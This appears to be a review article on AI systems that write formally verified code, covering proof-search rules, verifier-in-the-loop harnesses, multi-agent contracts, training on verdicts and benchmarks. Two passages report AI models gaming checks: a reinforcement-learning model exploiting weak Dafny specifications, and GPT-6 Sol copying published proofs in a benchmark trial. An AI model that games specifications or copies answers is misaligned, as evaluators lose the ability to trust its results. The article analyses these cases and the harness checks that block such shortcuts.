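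The experiments don't test any of this, because they involved no language model or verifier. Dantas and colleagues report 90,000 trials, all of which reached verification. In each trial, their program added up four random numbers drawn from the distribution the theorem assumes, with 10,000 trials for each of nine values of δ. The averages of 8.012 at δ = 0.5 and 39.876 at δ = 0.1 confirm the arithmetic. They list trials with real models as future work. They also acknowledge that δ may drift, and suggest that engineers monitor the recent success rate and reset the model's context if the rate falls below 0.3.

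The paper's formula for long runs is wrong, which matters to anyone setting a time limit. The paper claims that the probability of needing more than k attempts is at most α(1 − δ)ᵏ, where the constant α depends on δ. For δ = 0.5 and k = 10, this bound is less than 1%. The true probability is that of getting at most three heads in ten coin tosses, which is 176/1024, or about 17%. The formula doesn't account for the many ways failures can be spread over four stages. The simulation's 99th percentile at δ = 0.5 is 17 attempts, which is consistent with the correct figure. Elsewhere the paper gives the average as 4/δ − 3, which contradicts the theorem and implies that four stages that never fail could finish in a single attempt.

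### Lemur: assumptions that must become theorems

A model that can't prove a whole claim may still produce a useful intermediate step. Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2023) based the formal rules in *LEMUR* on this idea and proved them sound. The language models they used are now old, but the rules apply to any model.

In Lemur, a *property* is a condition attached to a line of a program. It is an *invariant* if it is true whenever a run reaches that line. *Assuming* a property q means changing the program so that a run stops if it reaches q's line while q is false. A property q implies a property p if p is an invariant of the changed program. Every property implies itself, and if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. Properties and their implications therefore form a category with at most one arrow from one object to another.

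The verifier answers "true", "false" or "unknown", and its first two answers are always right. The state of the search, called a *configuration*, has three parts:

- the program, which never changes;
- at most one current assumption;
- a list of goals, called the *trail*, which starts with the property we want to prove.

The search starts with no assumption and one goal. The rules below define how it may continue. In the table, q is either the current assumption or the newest goal, and p is the goal that q is meant to help prove.

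| Rule | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | the verifier answers "unknown" on p | the model suggests q, which becomes the assumption |
| Repair 1 | the answer is still "unknown" with q assumed | the model suggests a replacement for q |
| Decide | the verifier proves p with q assumed | q becomes the newest goal and is no longer assumed |
| Backtrack | the verifier can't prove the newest goal q | the search drops q and returns to p with another suggestion |
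| Repair 2 | the verifier refutes the newest goal q | the search returns to p with a repaired version of q |
| Success 1 | the verifier proves the newest goal without any assumption | the original property is proved |
| Success 2 | the verifier also proves p with "not q" assumed, and q is stable | the original property is proved |
| Fail | the verifier refutes the original property while it is the only goal | the original property is false |

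Wu and colleagues work through a program in which x starts at 0 and a loop keeps adding 4. The goal is to show that x is never 30, which is true because x is always a multiple of 4. (The paper's remark that x is never divisible by 3 is wrong, since x reaches 12.) The problem is surprisingly hard for verification tools. In a 2023 competition, 19 of the 24 participating tools failed on a similar one.

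1. The verifier answers "unknown", so Propose applies. Suppose the model suggests "x is even".
2. That is an invariant, but it doesn't rule out 30, and the verifier again answers "unknown". Repair 1 applies, and the model strengthens its suggestion to "x is a multiple of 4".
3. With this assumed, the verifier proves that x is never 30. Decide adds "x is a multiple of 4" to the trail as a goal.
4. The verifier proves the new goal by induction, since 0 is a multiple of 4 and adding 4 to a multiple of 4 gives another. Success 1 ends the search.

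Success 1 is sound because each goal on the trail implies the one before it, so once the verifier proves the last goal, the original follows.

Suppose the model had instead suggested that x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. This is false when the loop begins, so adding it as an assumption stops every run at that point. The verifier then correctly reports that x is never 30 in the runs that remain, but a system that accepted this answer would have proved nothing about the original program. Lemur avoids this because Decide also makes the suggestion a goal to be proved. The verifier refutes it, and the search has to backtrack.

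Success 2 uses a suggestion that may be false. If p holds both when q is true and when q is false, then p always holds. This argument needs q to be *stable*, meaning that q doesn't switch between true and false during a run. Let q be "x doesn't leave remainder 4 when divided by 8", checked at the start of each pass through the loop. It is true when x is 0 and false when x is 4. Suppose the claim to be proved is that x is never 8, which is false. If we assume q, the run stops when x is 4. If we assume "not q", it stops when x is 0. Neither run reaches 8, so both checks succeed, and requiring q to be stable blocks this proof.

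The rules alone don't guarantee that the search ends. The model could keep making useless suggestions for one goal, or the trail could keep growing. Wu and colleagues limit the number of suggestions per goal and require each new goal to concern an earlier line than the goal it supports. They prove that with both limits the procedure always stops with "success", "fail" or "unknown". However, the limits may prevent the search from proving a property it could otherwise have proved, for example if the only helpful invariant belongs to the same line as the goal.

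Using GPT-4, Lemur solved 107 of 133 small problems, each with one loop. ESBMC, the verifier it used, solved 68 on its own, and Code2Inv, a system trained to find loop invariants, solved 92. On 47 harder competition problems, Lemur solved 25, while ESBMC and another leading tool, UAutomizer, solved one each. Wu and colleagues had chosen those 47 because the two tools couldn't solve them in ten minutes, so the comparison overstates Lemur's general advantage. All 47 programs were also short, under 150 tokens. Still, GPT-4 consistently found the "multiple of 4" invariant, which tools that build invariants from the operators already in a program tend to miss because the program contains no division or remainder.

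### Polynomial functors: composing code and proofs

Lemur combines proofs about one program. Software consists of many components, so we would also like to combine the proofs about each component when we combine the components. Aberlé's framework, formalised in the proof assistant Agda, does this with *polynomial functors*.

A polynomial functor can describe an interface. Let A be the set of requests that a component accepts, and for each request a, let B(a) be the set of possible answers. The functor sends a set X to

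p(X) = Σ X^B(a), summed over all a in A.

An element of p(X) is a request together with an element of X for each possible answer. We can read it as "ask this, then continue in a way that depends on the answer". For a component that compares two numbers, each request is a pair of numbers with two possible answers, yes and no, so each pair contributes a term X².

Implementing one interface with another means giving, for each request to the first, a procedure that makes requests to the second and ends with an answer. For example, insertion sort can sort a list by calling `place`, which inserts one item into an ordered list. `place` can in turn call a comparison component. Substituting the second implementation into the first gives a sorting procedure that only requests comparisons. Sorting three items takes three calls to `place`, which make at most 0, 1 and 2 comparisons, or at most three in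 total.

In a contract for such an interface, the precondition defines which requests are legitimate, and the postcondition defines which answers are acceptable. To prove that an implementation meets its contract, we may assume that every answer from the lower interface meets the lower contract. We must then show that the implementation makes only legitimate requests and that its own answer is acceptable. For example, to verify sorting, we assume that `place` returns an ordered rearrangement whenever it receives an ordered list, and to verify `place`, we assume that comparisons are correct.

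When we substitute one implementation into another, we can make the same substitution in the proofs. The proof about `place` supplies what the proof about sorting assumed, so we don't have to verify the combined program from scratch.

Someone still has to choose the contracts, as with the middle condition between two program steps. The substitution argument itself doesn't rely on an adjunction.

### Architectures whose certificates survive translation

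Polynomial functors describe requests and answers between components. Some categorical models describe the arrangement of a whole AI system instead. de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a category called ArchAgents in which each object is an *architecture*, the blueprint of an AI agent. An architecture has three parts:

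- a *syntax* category, which says which modules exist and how we may connect them;
- a *knowledge* category, which says what kinds of information the agent can hold and how it may transform them;
- a *constraint* layer, which says how the other two parts relate and what conditions a working agent must meet.

The paper illustrates the first two parts with a car assembly line. The syntax requires the axle to be in place before the wheels go on. The knowledge layer covers how to do each job, such as whether a worker tightens the bolts one by one or a robot tightens them all together.

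A module may use several kinds of knowledge, and several modules may share one kind, so the constraint layer connects syntax and knowledge with a *profunctor*, which is more flexible than a functor. It assigns a set of permitted interactions, possibly empty, to each pair of a module interface s and a kind of knowledge k. An arrow from one architecture to another translates the structure of the first into the second. A concrete agent is an interpretation of an architecture in some category of implementations.

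We could describe a propose-verify loop by treating the proposer and verifier as modules and the counterexamples found so far as a kind of knowledge. One constraint would be that no candidate leaves the system without the verifier's approval. This description would make two designs easier to compare, but it wouldn't prove that either is sound, since that depends on the verifier.

*Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (Banu, 2026) applies the idea to *harnesses*, the software that manages a language model's prompts, tools, memory and workflow. The paper reuses names from ArchAgents but narrows the meaning of two of them. The knowledge part is a collection of certificates, and the part that links knowledge to the rest is a map that assigns a language model to each stage of the work.

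A certificate here consists of a claim, the values of the parameters in the claim, and evidence that a program can replay to check the claim. Two examples of claims are that the system serves critical operations under any load and that a feedback mechanism settles instead of oscillating.

Engineers often move agents between software frameworks, and a translation might silently lose a safety check. Banu built translators to five frameworks and tested whether three types of certificate survived. After each translation, the software checks that every claim, its parameters and its evidence remain, then replays the evidence. All the certificates passed for all five frameworks, although two of the translations rearranged the workflow considerably.

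Banu points out that being a functor isn't enough to preserve certificates, so the software checks them explicitly by replaying them. The guarantee therefore comes from the replay, and category theory provides the terms for describing it. For four of the frameworks, the translator produces a configuration file, and replaying a certificate against copied parameters doesn't show that the new framework will act on them. The translator for the fifth, LangGraph, avoids some of this doubt by calling the same code for each stage as the original system does. An earlier version that rewrote the logic for LangGraph needed ten rounds of code review before it behaved like the original.

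The certificates also don't establish whether the model's output is correct. A certificate could show that every answer passes through a checking stage, but the checker could still approve bad answers. Banu presents this separation between the harness and the model's output as an advantage, because a certificate about the harness remains valid when someone swaps in another model. In an experiment with two models on a single task, the rule for handing work to a stronger model worked as intended with both.

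### Diagram of Thought: validation as a closure operator

*On the Diagram of Thought* (Zhang, Yuan and Yao, 2024) describes a system whose mathematics includes an adjunction. A single language model switches between three roles. As proposer it states a proposition, as critic it marks a proposition "validated" or "invalidated", and as summariser it combines selected validated propositions into an answer. Alongside ordinary text, the model writes fixed-format records of which steps depend on which. A separate program ensures the records are well formed and can call a solver to check some of them. The mathematical guarantees apply only to these records.

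The general theory uses a *topos*, a kind of category that behaves enough like the category of sets to have its own logic. For the main results, sets are enough. Let S be the set of all possible situations. A proposition is the subset of S in which it is true, so a smaller set makes a stronger claim. Validation is an operation c on these subsets that satisfies four conditions for all P and Q:

- P ⊆ c(P);
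- if P ⊆ Q, then c(P) ⊆ c(Q);
- c(c(P)) = c(P);
- c(P ∩ Q) = c(P) ∩ c(Q).

The first three properties make c a *closure operator*. A proposition P counts as validated if c(P) = P. The summary of several validated propositions is their intersection, the set of situations in which all of them are true. Zhang and colleagues prove that the summary is itself validated. They also prove that summarising two groups separately and then intersecting the results gives the same answer as summarising everything at once, so separate lines of reasoning can be combined in any order.

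The adjunction relates c to the inclusion of validated propositions in all propositions. For every validated Q,

c(P) ⊆ Q exactly when P ⊆ Q.

The first three conditions imply that c is left adjoint to inclusion, like the least repair of a plan. It repairs a claim by weakening it until it passes. Such repairs exist for every proposal only when every meet of verified proposals is verified, so the adjunction already implies that a summary is validated.

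Zhang and colleagues derive this result from the fourth condition, although the first three are enough. The fourth condition matters when the inputs haven't been validated yet. Suppose that S is the set of whole numbers and c fills the gaps in a set, so that c({0, 2}) = {0, 1, 2}. This operation satisfies the first three conditions but not the fourth. If P = {0, 2} and Q = {1}, validating first and then intersecting gives {1}, while intersecting first gives the empty set.

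In the paper's general version, propositions needn't be subsets, and a construction called *sheafification* replaces c. Sheafification is also a left adjoint, and it preserves finite limits, which generalise intersections. The proof uses this preservation to show that validating a summary gives the same result as summarising the validated steps. It then uses the adjunction's unit to compare the result with the original set of situations. Among the models discussed here, this is the clearest case of a published proof that depends on an adjunction. Lemur's soundness proof uses chains of implications instead, and the proof of the 4/δ bound adds up averages.

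This mathematics is hard to connect to what a language model does. Zhang and colleagues call their assumptions "idealized, normative conditions", and one of them is that the critic validates exactly the propositions with c(P) = P. Their worked example, which asks whether the point (4, 6) satisfies x > 2, y > 5 and x < 10, violates this assumption. The critic validates 4 > 2 but invalidates 6 > 0 because it is true but irrelevant. Both propositions are true in every situation, so both equal the whole set S, and c(S) = S. Under the theory, the critic can't validate one and invalidate the other, because the theory has no way to represent relevance.

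The paper's consistency theorem is also weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees that the summary isn't empty if some situation satisfies all the selected propositions, but we usually want to know whether such a situation exists. For example, the propositions x < 3 and x > 5 are each satisfiable, but no number satisfies both.

As with filtering, the laws don't make the verdicts reliable. All four conditions hold even if c leaves every proposition unchanged, in which case false propositions also count as validated. In Diagram of Thought, accuracy depends on the solver for the records it checks, and on the language model's judgement of its own proposals for the rest.

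## How is verification built into generation instead of added at the end?

A verifier can influence the work long before a candidate is finished. Its verdict can determine whether an agent may proceed, what separate agents guarantee to one another, or what a model learns from. It can also expose a bad design while the code is still incomplete. The verifier may be the same one that would otherwise run at the end, but building it into generation changes when it runs, who gets the result, and how much information the result includes.

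### A gate the agent can't pass

In a system called Aria, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, had an ordinary coding agent write proofs for Rocq. The agent is Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. Earlier systems prescribed how to look for a proof, for example by predicting one tactic at a time. Aria gives the agent a whole lemma and lets it choose its own approach, while a harness controls what it may edit and what counts as finished. For each lemma:

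1. The agent reads the source file, from which the researchers have removed the original proof, and writes a new proof into it.
2. The harness inspects each edit before it takes effect. It blocks edits that import new modules, assume the goal as an axiom, or use `Admitted`, a Rocq command that accepts a statement without proof.
3. When the agent's turn ends, Rocq checks the file one proof step at a time. The harness also confirms that the lemma is still there and unaltered.
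4. If a step fails, the harness returns the line, the error message and the *pending goal*, which is what remained to be proved at that point. It stops any step that runs for more than 300 seconds and reports a timeout in the same way.
5. The agent revises the proof in the same session, so it can still see its earlier attempts. The cycle ends when Rocq accepts the proof or the agent has used up its 30 retries.

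Suppose the lemma is that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", and the agent's last step uses the hypothesis P where it needs Q. The harness identifies that step and reports Q as the pending goal. If the harness only rejected the proof, the agent would have to work out which step was wrong and what it should have proved there.

The main test was Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. Proofs in Iris can take an expert hours or days. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core modules without expert help. The agent proved 3,373 of them (79.2%) on the first attempt and used the feedback to repair its proofs of the other 884, which took at most 28 retries each.

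Iris's original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues cut off the agent's network access and report that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, its proofs differ from the originals. Aria also proved 72 lemmas that had no Lean proofs, taken from an unfinished Lean translation of Iris. But Rocq proofs of the same mathematics exist, so this test doesn't rule out help from memory either.

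Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, try to define what separates a check of this kind from mere advice. They study agents that alternate between reasoning and calling tools, and by "verification" they mean checking one result of one run, with no proof about other runs. A check must meet four conditions:

- *Externality*: the verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work.
- *Authority*: the controlling program enforces the verdict, and the agent can't ignore it.
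- *Pairing*: each verifier checks work at one level only, such as the whole request, its division into subtasks, or a single step. A rejection then shows where the fault arose and how much to redo.
- *Bounded termination*: each level allows a fixed number of rejections. When they run out, the agent declines to answer and names the level that failed.

Aria clearly meets the first two conditions, and its retry limit serves the purpose of the fourth. Pairing matters less for Aria, because it works on one lemma at a time and the statement is fixed.

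Afoud and Wu's pilot tested a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on five questions that each require linking four facts. Two versions without checks, one of which planned its steps in advance, gave no correct answers in 20 runs. They either reached the step limit or, when it was removed, kept calling the same tool until the provider cut them off. A version with simple programmed checks, such as whether an answer is empty or of the wrong type, answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. The second pass repeated the first exactly, so this amounts to four of the five questions.

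The pilot can't show that the checks caused the improvement. The checked version also had loop controls that the others lacked, including one that blocks repeated identical actions. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone may have prevented the endless tool calls.

With a planner added, the checked version in the VReAct pilot answered correctly in only one run of ten. In one failure, the second step of the plan returned a person, and the third step treated that person as a region whose coast someone had explored. Every step passed its check because each answer was non-empty, of the type its step expected, and present in the retrieved text. The full VReAct design has a verifier for how the steps fit together, but the pilot didn't include it.

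### Contracts negotiated between agents

Most tools that use language models to write contracts verify called functions first and their callers afterwards. If verifying a caller then requires a guarantee that the called function's finished contract lacks, these tools have no way to go back and add it.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, give every function in a C program its own agent, and only that agent may change the function's contract. It doesn't wait for other agents. It assumes contracts for the functions its own function calls, writes its own contract and annotations, and checks them with Frama-C/WP, a verifier for C whose last two letters stand for "weakest precondition". The agents then exchange two kinds of message:

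- A *Supply* tells the callers that a function's contract has changed, so they must recheck their proofs.
- A *Demand* asks a called function for a stronger postcondition or a weaker precondition.

In one of the paper's examples, `main` calls `reverse` on the array [1, 2, 3], and `reverse` calls `swap` to exchange items from the two ends. Suppose the first contracts are poor. The contract for `swap(a, i, j)` requires i ≥ j as well as valid memory at both positions. The contract for `reverse` requires only that the length n isn't negative, and promises nothing about the result.

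1. The first call is `swap(a, 0, 2)`, which would need 0 ≥ 2. The agent for `reverse` sends a Demand, and the agent for `swap` drops the condition because the code doesn't need it.
2. `swap` really does need valid memory, and n ≥ 0 doesn't guarantee that. The agent for `reverse` therefore strengthens its own precondition to require n valid cells. A Supply informs `main`, which has just created a three-item array and so meets the new condition.
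3. `main` has to prove that the array is now [3, 2, 1]. Its agent sends a Demand for the postcondition that item k of the result is item n − 1 − k of the original, and the agent for `reverse` proves this using the contract of `swap`.

These messages carry the same precondition reasoning that works backwards through a program. Suppose a caller runs c₁, then calls a function with precondition R and postcondition E, then runs c₂, and must get from P to Q. If E contains everything the caller knows after the call, the caller's proof needs

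sp(c₁, P) ⊆ R and E ⊆ wlp(c₂, Q).

If the first inclusion fails, someone has to either enlarge R, through a Demand for a weaker precondition, or shrink P, which strengthens the caller's precondition and is followed by a Supply to its own callers. By the adjunction, wlp(c₁, R) is the weakest precondition the caller can adopt if R doesn't change. If the second inclusion fails, the caller has to request a smaller E, and the largest that works is wlp(c₂, Q). The called function's agent then has to show that its code gets from R to the new E, which may lead to further Demands.

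The agents only approximate these sets. A language model proposes the conditions, and Frama-C checks that they are sufficient, so a Demand may be stricter than the caller needs.

At first, many proofs rest on contracts that nobody has proved. As in Lemur, each assumption must be proved before the result is accepted. An agent has *converged* when it has proved all its obligations and has no messages waiting. If all the agents for some part of a program have converged, the proved properties hold whenever the preconditions of that part's entry functions hold. Each agent has a limited number of work cycles, so the process always stops, though possibly before the agents converge.

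The largest test was a parser for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. The parser has about 20,000 lines of code, 210 functions, and call chains up to 16 deep. Using Claude Opus 4.5, VERDICT proved every check for runtime errors, such as invalid memory access, in 339 minutes on average. PREGUSS, a tool that works upwards from called functions to their callers, proved 58.3% of the checks in 4,209 minutes, or nearly three days.

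The parser isn't fully verified, though. About 9% of the goals from the agents' own contracts and annotations remained unproved, and any runtime-error proof that depends on one of them is incomplete. The absence of runtime errors also doesn't show that the parser accepts the right certificates.

### Code and proof written together

The way a program stores its data can make its proof much harder, and an agent that writes all the code before starting the proof discovers this late. *Deductive synthesis*, an older approach to generating programs, avoids the problem by deriving the program and its proof together from a formal specification. *Inductive synthesis* starts from examples instead, and *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes the resulting program as merely a hypothesis.

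*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a system called IDS. Some of its agents develop code and proof together in small steps. Another agent studies failed attempts and suggests helper lemmas or an entirely new design. A simple example is a counter that must read 0 when new and one higher after each increment.

1. The agent decides to represent the count by the length of a list. A new counter is the empty list, and reading it returns the length. The agent proves the first requirement.
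2. It marks the increment function and the second requirement as `Admitted`. Rocq accepts the unfinished file.
3. It defines incrementing as adding an item to the list and proves the second requirement. Nothing is now `Admitted`, and Rocq accepts the finished file.

Aria's harness blocks `Admitted` from the start, whereas IDS uses it as a placeholder and removes it by the end. Agarwal and colleagues write that Rocq's verdicts have "no false positives or false negatives" and extend to partial work, but this is too strong for partial work. If the agent defined incrementing as doing nothing and left the second requirement `Admitted`, Rocq would accept the file even though the requirement would be false and therefore impossible to prove. IDS therefore also tracks how many proofs are still open and returns to an earlier version if the work stalls.

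The researchers tested IDS on seven specifications for distributed key-value stores, which are databases with copies on several machines. One requires that clients always see their own earlier writes. The best-known one, from the Chapar project, requires *causal consistency*, which means that if one update could have influenced another, nobody may see the second without the first.

On Chapar, IDS first stored all of a machine's data as one large object. The proof had to deal with every key and message at once and got stuck, so IDS went back and gave each key its own small table, which split the proof into one easy case per key. IDS finished in 10 hours for $148, while the experts had reportedly needed 9 to 12 months. Chapar's proof is public, so the model may have seen it. But OpenAI's Codex agent failed in all three of its runs with the same model (GPT-5.4), prompt and budget, so memory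 alone doesn't explain the result.

IDS succeeded in at least two of three runs on each of the seven specifications, taking about 6.8 hours and $106 each on average. Codex and Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) each did so on two of them. People wrote all seven specifications, six as part of the same project.

Because IDS can change the design until late in the process, it can also search for fast code. It measures each implementation as soon as the code can run, even before the proof is complete, and uses the results to choose the next design. On six specifications, this made the final programs on average 1.42 times as fast as those IDS produced without the measurements.

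### Verdicts as training data

A verifier can also shape the proposer before it receives a user's request. In Propose, Solve, Verify, Wilf and colleagues train a model called the solver to write verified Rust programs. Their "proposer" of practice problems is better called a problem-setter. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver writes ten programs for each specification, and Verus checks them.
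2. The system keeps at most one accepted program per specification and fine-tunes the original model on these programs.
3. The share of accepted programs gives each specification a label: easy (at least 80%), medium (20% to 80%), hard (below 20%) or impossible (none).
4. The problem-setter sees twelve labelled examples, three of each kind, and writes new specifications of a requested difficulty. Verus removes the malformed ones, and the rest join the pool for the next round.

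The solver doesn't learn from rejected programs. Verus is incomplete, meaning it can reject correct programs, so penalising every rejection during training could teach the solver to avoid correct code.

The trained solver's first attempts succeeded up to 9.6 times as often as a baseline's. That ratio comes from MBPP-Verified, a set of 78 small programming tasks, where the solver's success rate was 36.8% and the baseline's was 3.8%. The baseline was the same 3-billion-parameter model, also trained over several rounds on its own accepted programs, but without new problems.

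This comparison makes the method look better than it is. Both models trained on the specifications of the test tasks, though not on human solutions to them, and the baseline did worse than AlphaVerus, which relies on prompting alone and scored 6.5%. When both models trained on a different set of problems, the method's rate on MBPP-Verified was 25.3%, 2.3 times the baseline's 11.0%. That result is probably a better guide to performance on new tasks.

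The verdicts helped the problem-setter only a little. Without the difficulty labels, the solver's average score across all the tests fell from 43.3 to 40.9. The problem-setter also controlled difficulty poorly, since the solver passed 55% of the time on specifications meant to be easy and 36% of the time on those meant to be hard.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, used a method that does learn from failures. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight programs for each Dafny task. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise or if it altered the specification. The training compares each reward r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its group of eight:

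advantage = (r − μ) / σ.

If two of the eight programs verify and six don't compile, the mean reward μ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the successful programs more likely and the others less likely. If all eight get the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Problems that the model solves only some of the time are therefore especially useful.

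In Tan's first experiment, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had learned to exploit weak specifications, much as p3 does in the sorting example. Tan then removed the underspecified and vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its programs using Dafny's feedback. The pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two experiments used different tasks, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result was exploitation. Weak specifications are also a problem when a check comes only at the end, but training makes the problem worse because it rewards the model for finding the weaknesses.

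### How much do early checks help?

Agarwal and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. In one altered version of IDS, the agent had to finalize the implementation before proving it correct. In another, the agent still developed code and proof together, but Rocq returned only "accept" or "reject", without the error or the pending goal. The table gives the number of successes in three runs per specification and of tasks solved on VERINA, a set of smaller Lean problems.

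| Specification | Full IDS | Code first, proof afterwards | Accept or reject only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapar causal consistency | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Read your writes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Monotonic writes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both of these together | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotonic reads | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| New causal consistency | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled causal consistency | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All runs (of 21) | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| VERINA tasks (of 189) | 176 | 160 | 110 |

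Writing the code first was disastrous for the databases but reduced the number of VERINA tasks solved by only 16, plausibly because the design of a short program rarely makes it impractical to prove. Removing the details from the feedback hurt results more in both settings. Checking early is therefore not enough if the agent learns only that something is wrong. De Moura's complaint about bare pass-or-fail verdicts looks stronger here than it did for Dafny, though the system still solved 110 VERINA tasks with such verdicts.

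The same researchers also tried checking only at the end. They had Codex write just the code for four of the database properties, with 100 attempts at each, then tested the implementation selected from each batch and tried to prove it correct. One of the four passed when Codex had the formal specification, and none did when it had only an ordinary-language description.

Lin and colleagues tested VERDICT without its Demand messages, which let callers request better contracts. On two parts of the X.509 parser with call chains 8 and 10 deep, the share of contract and annotation goals proved fell from 99.7% to 81% with Opus and 84% with Sonnet. The share hardly changed on four programs with shallow call chains. Frama-C ran throughout in both versions, so the experiment measures the value of these requests, not the value of checking early. It used only one run per setting.

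Wilf and colleagues compared their solver with one trained on all the programs it generated, including those Verus had rejected. Without the filtering, first-attempt success fell by about half on all three test sets. On Dafny2Verus, a collection of translated Dafny problems, it fell from 65.6% to 31.8%. Using a verifier to select training data is therefore much more effective than using it only to score the final model.

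Kan and colleagues ran no such comparison for Aria. The 79.2% success rate on first attempts suggests that a single check at the end would have accepted about four lemmas in five. Only a trial of repeated fresh attempts would show how many of the other 884 needed the feedback. Tan tested a Lean agent that splits a proof into subgoals and revises them. Its pass rate on a pilot set was 69.2%, compared with 46.2% for repairing the whole proof directly. Both versions used verifier feedback, so this test doesn't compare early with late checking either.

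In the available comparisons, built-in checking helps most when many parts depend on one another. But the evidence is thin, because the database results rest on three runs per specification and each team built the weakened versions of its own system. A system designed from the start to check at the end might do better than one with a component removed.

### What built-in checking costs

Aria used about 380 hours of model time on the Iris lemmas. Lemmas took just over five minutes on average, but the hardest took 4.7 hours. These figures exclude Rocq's checking time, and the researchers used a flat-rate subscription, so the hours don't convert directly into a price.

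A weaker proposer slows the loop and sometimes makes it useless. Kimi K2.6, an open model, eventually proved all 40 lemmas that had short proofs, but took about seven times as long as Opus 4.7. It often failed on proofs longer than about fifty lines, even after 30 retries.

Accepted proofs can also be hard to maintain. In one early proof, Aria's agent handled each subgoal separately and repeated the same command many times, whereas the human expert had handled all the routine subgoals at once. A proof like the agent's is likely to break if someone later changes a definition and the subgoals change in number or order. Kan and colleagues therefore have a second agent rewrite accepted proofs for up to two rounds, and Rocq checks each rewrite. If the style still falls short, they keep the correct proof anyway.

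VERDICT saves time by spending more on language models. On the full X.509 parser, it cost 2.7 times as much as PREGUSS with Opus and 3.1 times as much with Sonnet, and the ratio was higher on smaller programs. Adding agents also has diminishing returns, because more of them start from assumed contracts and have to resolve conflicts later. Running 32 agents at once instead of one made one part of the parser only about seven times faster to process, cutting the time from 150 minutes to 21.

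Training in Wilf and colleagues' main experiment took about 24 hours on eight GPUs. On average, only 47.7% of the distinct specifications from the problem-setter were well formed. Without a check before the solver tried them, the computation needed to generate solutions would have increased 2.1-fold.

Simple checks can add very little computation. In the VReAct pilot, the checked agent without a planner read about 3% more tokens per run than the plain agent, though it wrote nearly twice as many. The programmed checks made no model calls themselves and led to eight of the nine corrections. A language-model judge produced the ninth. Another judge rejected all five plans it reviewed because they couldn't guarantee what a search would find.

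Early checking can save money, because failed runs also cost money. At the median cost per run, one run on each of the seven database specifications cost $744 with IDS, $880 with Codex and $885 with Claude Code. Most of the Codex and Claude Code cost went to specifications they never completed.

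## How well do AI systems now write formally verified code?

Before language models, verifying even a modest program could take experts years. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). As of 2009, verifying its 8,700 lines of C had taken about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, or 435 lines of verified code per person-year.

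As of late 2026, AI agents can usually write and prove a small function when given a sound specification, often within minutes and for about a dollar or less. In early 2026 they still failed on most of the harder textbook algorithms. Under one engineer's supervision, agents have written almost nine times as much code as seL4 contains, but for much of it they proved only that it has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array.

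### Three tasks behind the scores

A score for "verified code" can measure any of three tasks:

1. *Proof only.* The model gets a specification and a finished program, and writes the proof.
2. *Code and proof.* The model gets a specification, and writes the program and the proof.
3. *Specification, code and proof.* The model gets a description in ordinary language and writes all three.

The second task can be easier than the first, because the model can choose a program that is easy to prove correct. A model that has to verify insertion sort on arrays must find Filliâtre's invariant, in which one value is temporarily missing. If it only has to meet a sorting specification, it can write insertion sort on lists and prove it by a short induction. In the third task, it could even choose "ordered and of the same length" as the specification and satisfy it by returning a list of zeros. A score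 for the third task therefore means little unless someone also checks the specifications.

The Lean benchmark VERINA (2025) has 189 problems and scores models on writing code, specifications and proofs, both separately and in combination. CLEVER, also in Lean, has 161 problems adapted from ordinary programming exercises. For each problem, the model must write a specification from a description and, separately, write a program and prove that it meets a specification the benchmark supplies.

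### Proving code that already exists

The newest results are for proof-only tasks. *SeVerus* (November 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can rebuild the proofs in public Verus projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did substantially better on it than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the comparison wasn't like for like, because Sonnet is an older model and each model ran in its own company's agent software.

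In 11 attempts during a preliminary trial, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original project and copied its proofs. Verus accepts a copied proof because it is as valid as a new one, but copying makes the score useless as a measure of skill. The benchmark's checker blocks other shortcuts by requiring the executable code to be byte-for-byte identical to the original and the contracts to be unchanged. It also rejects `assume` and `admit`, commands that make Verus accept a statement without proof, in the function and any helpers it depends on.

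In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reported a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on VeriContest, a set of competitive-programming problems in Rust. The researchers picked the 50 problems with the longest published Verus proofs, which add between 527 and 1,777 lines to the code. Opus 5.5 proved 49 of them, 36% on the first attempt. The median proof took 6.1 minutes and cost $0.92.

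The published proofs had been on GitHub since May 2026, before Opus 5.5 came out, so its training data may have included them. The modest first-attempt rate of 36% suggests that the model didn't simply reproduce them, but it could have reused helpful invariants from them. That rate is also the fairer one to compare with VeriContest's original scores, which allow each model only one attempt.

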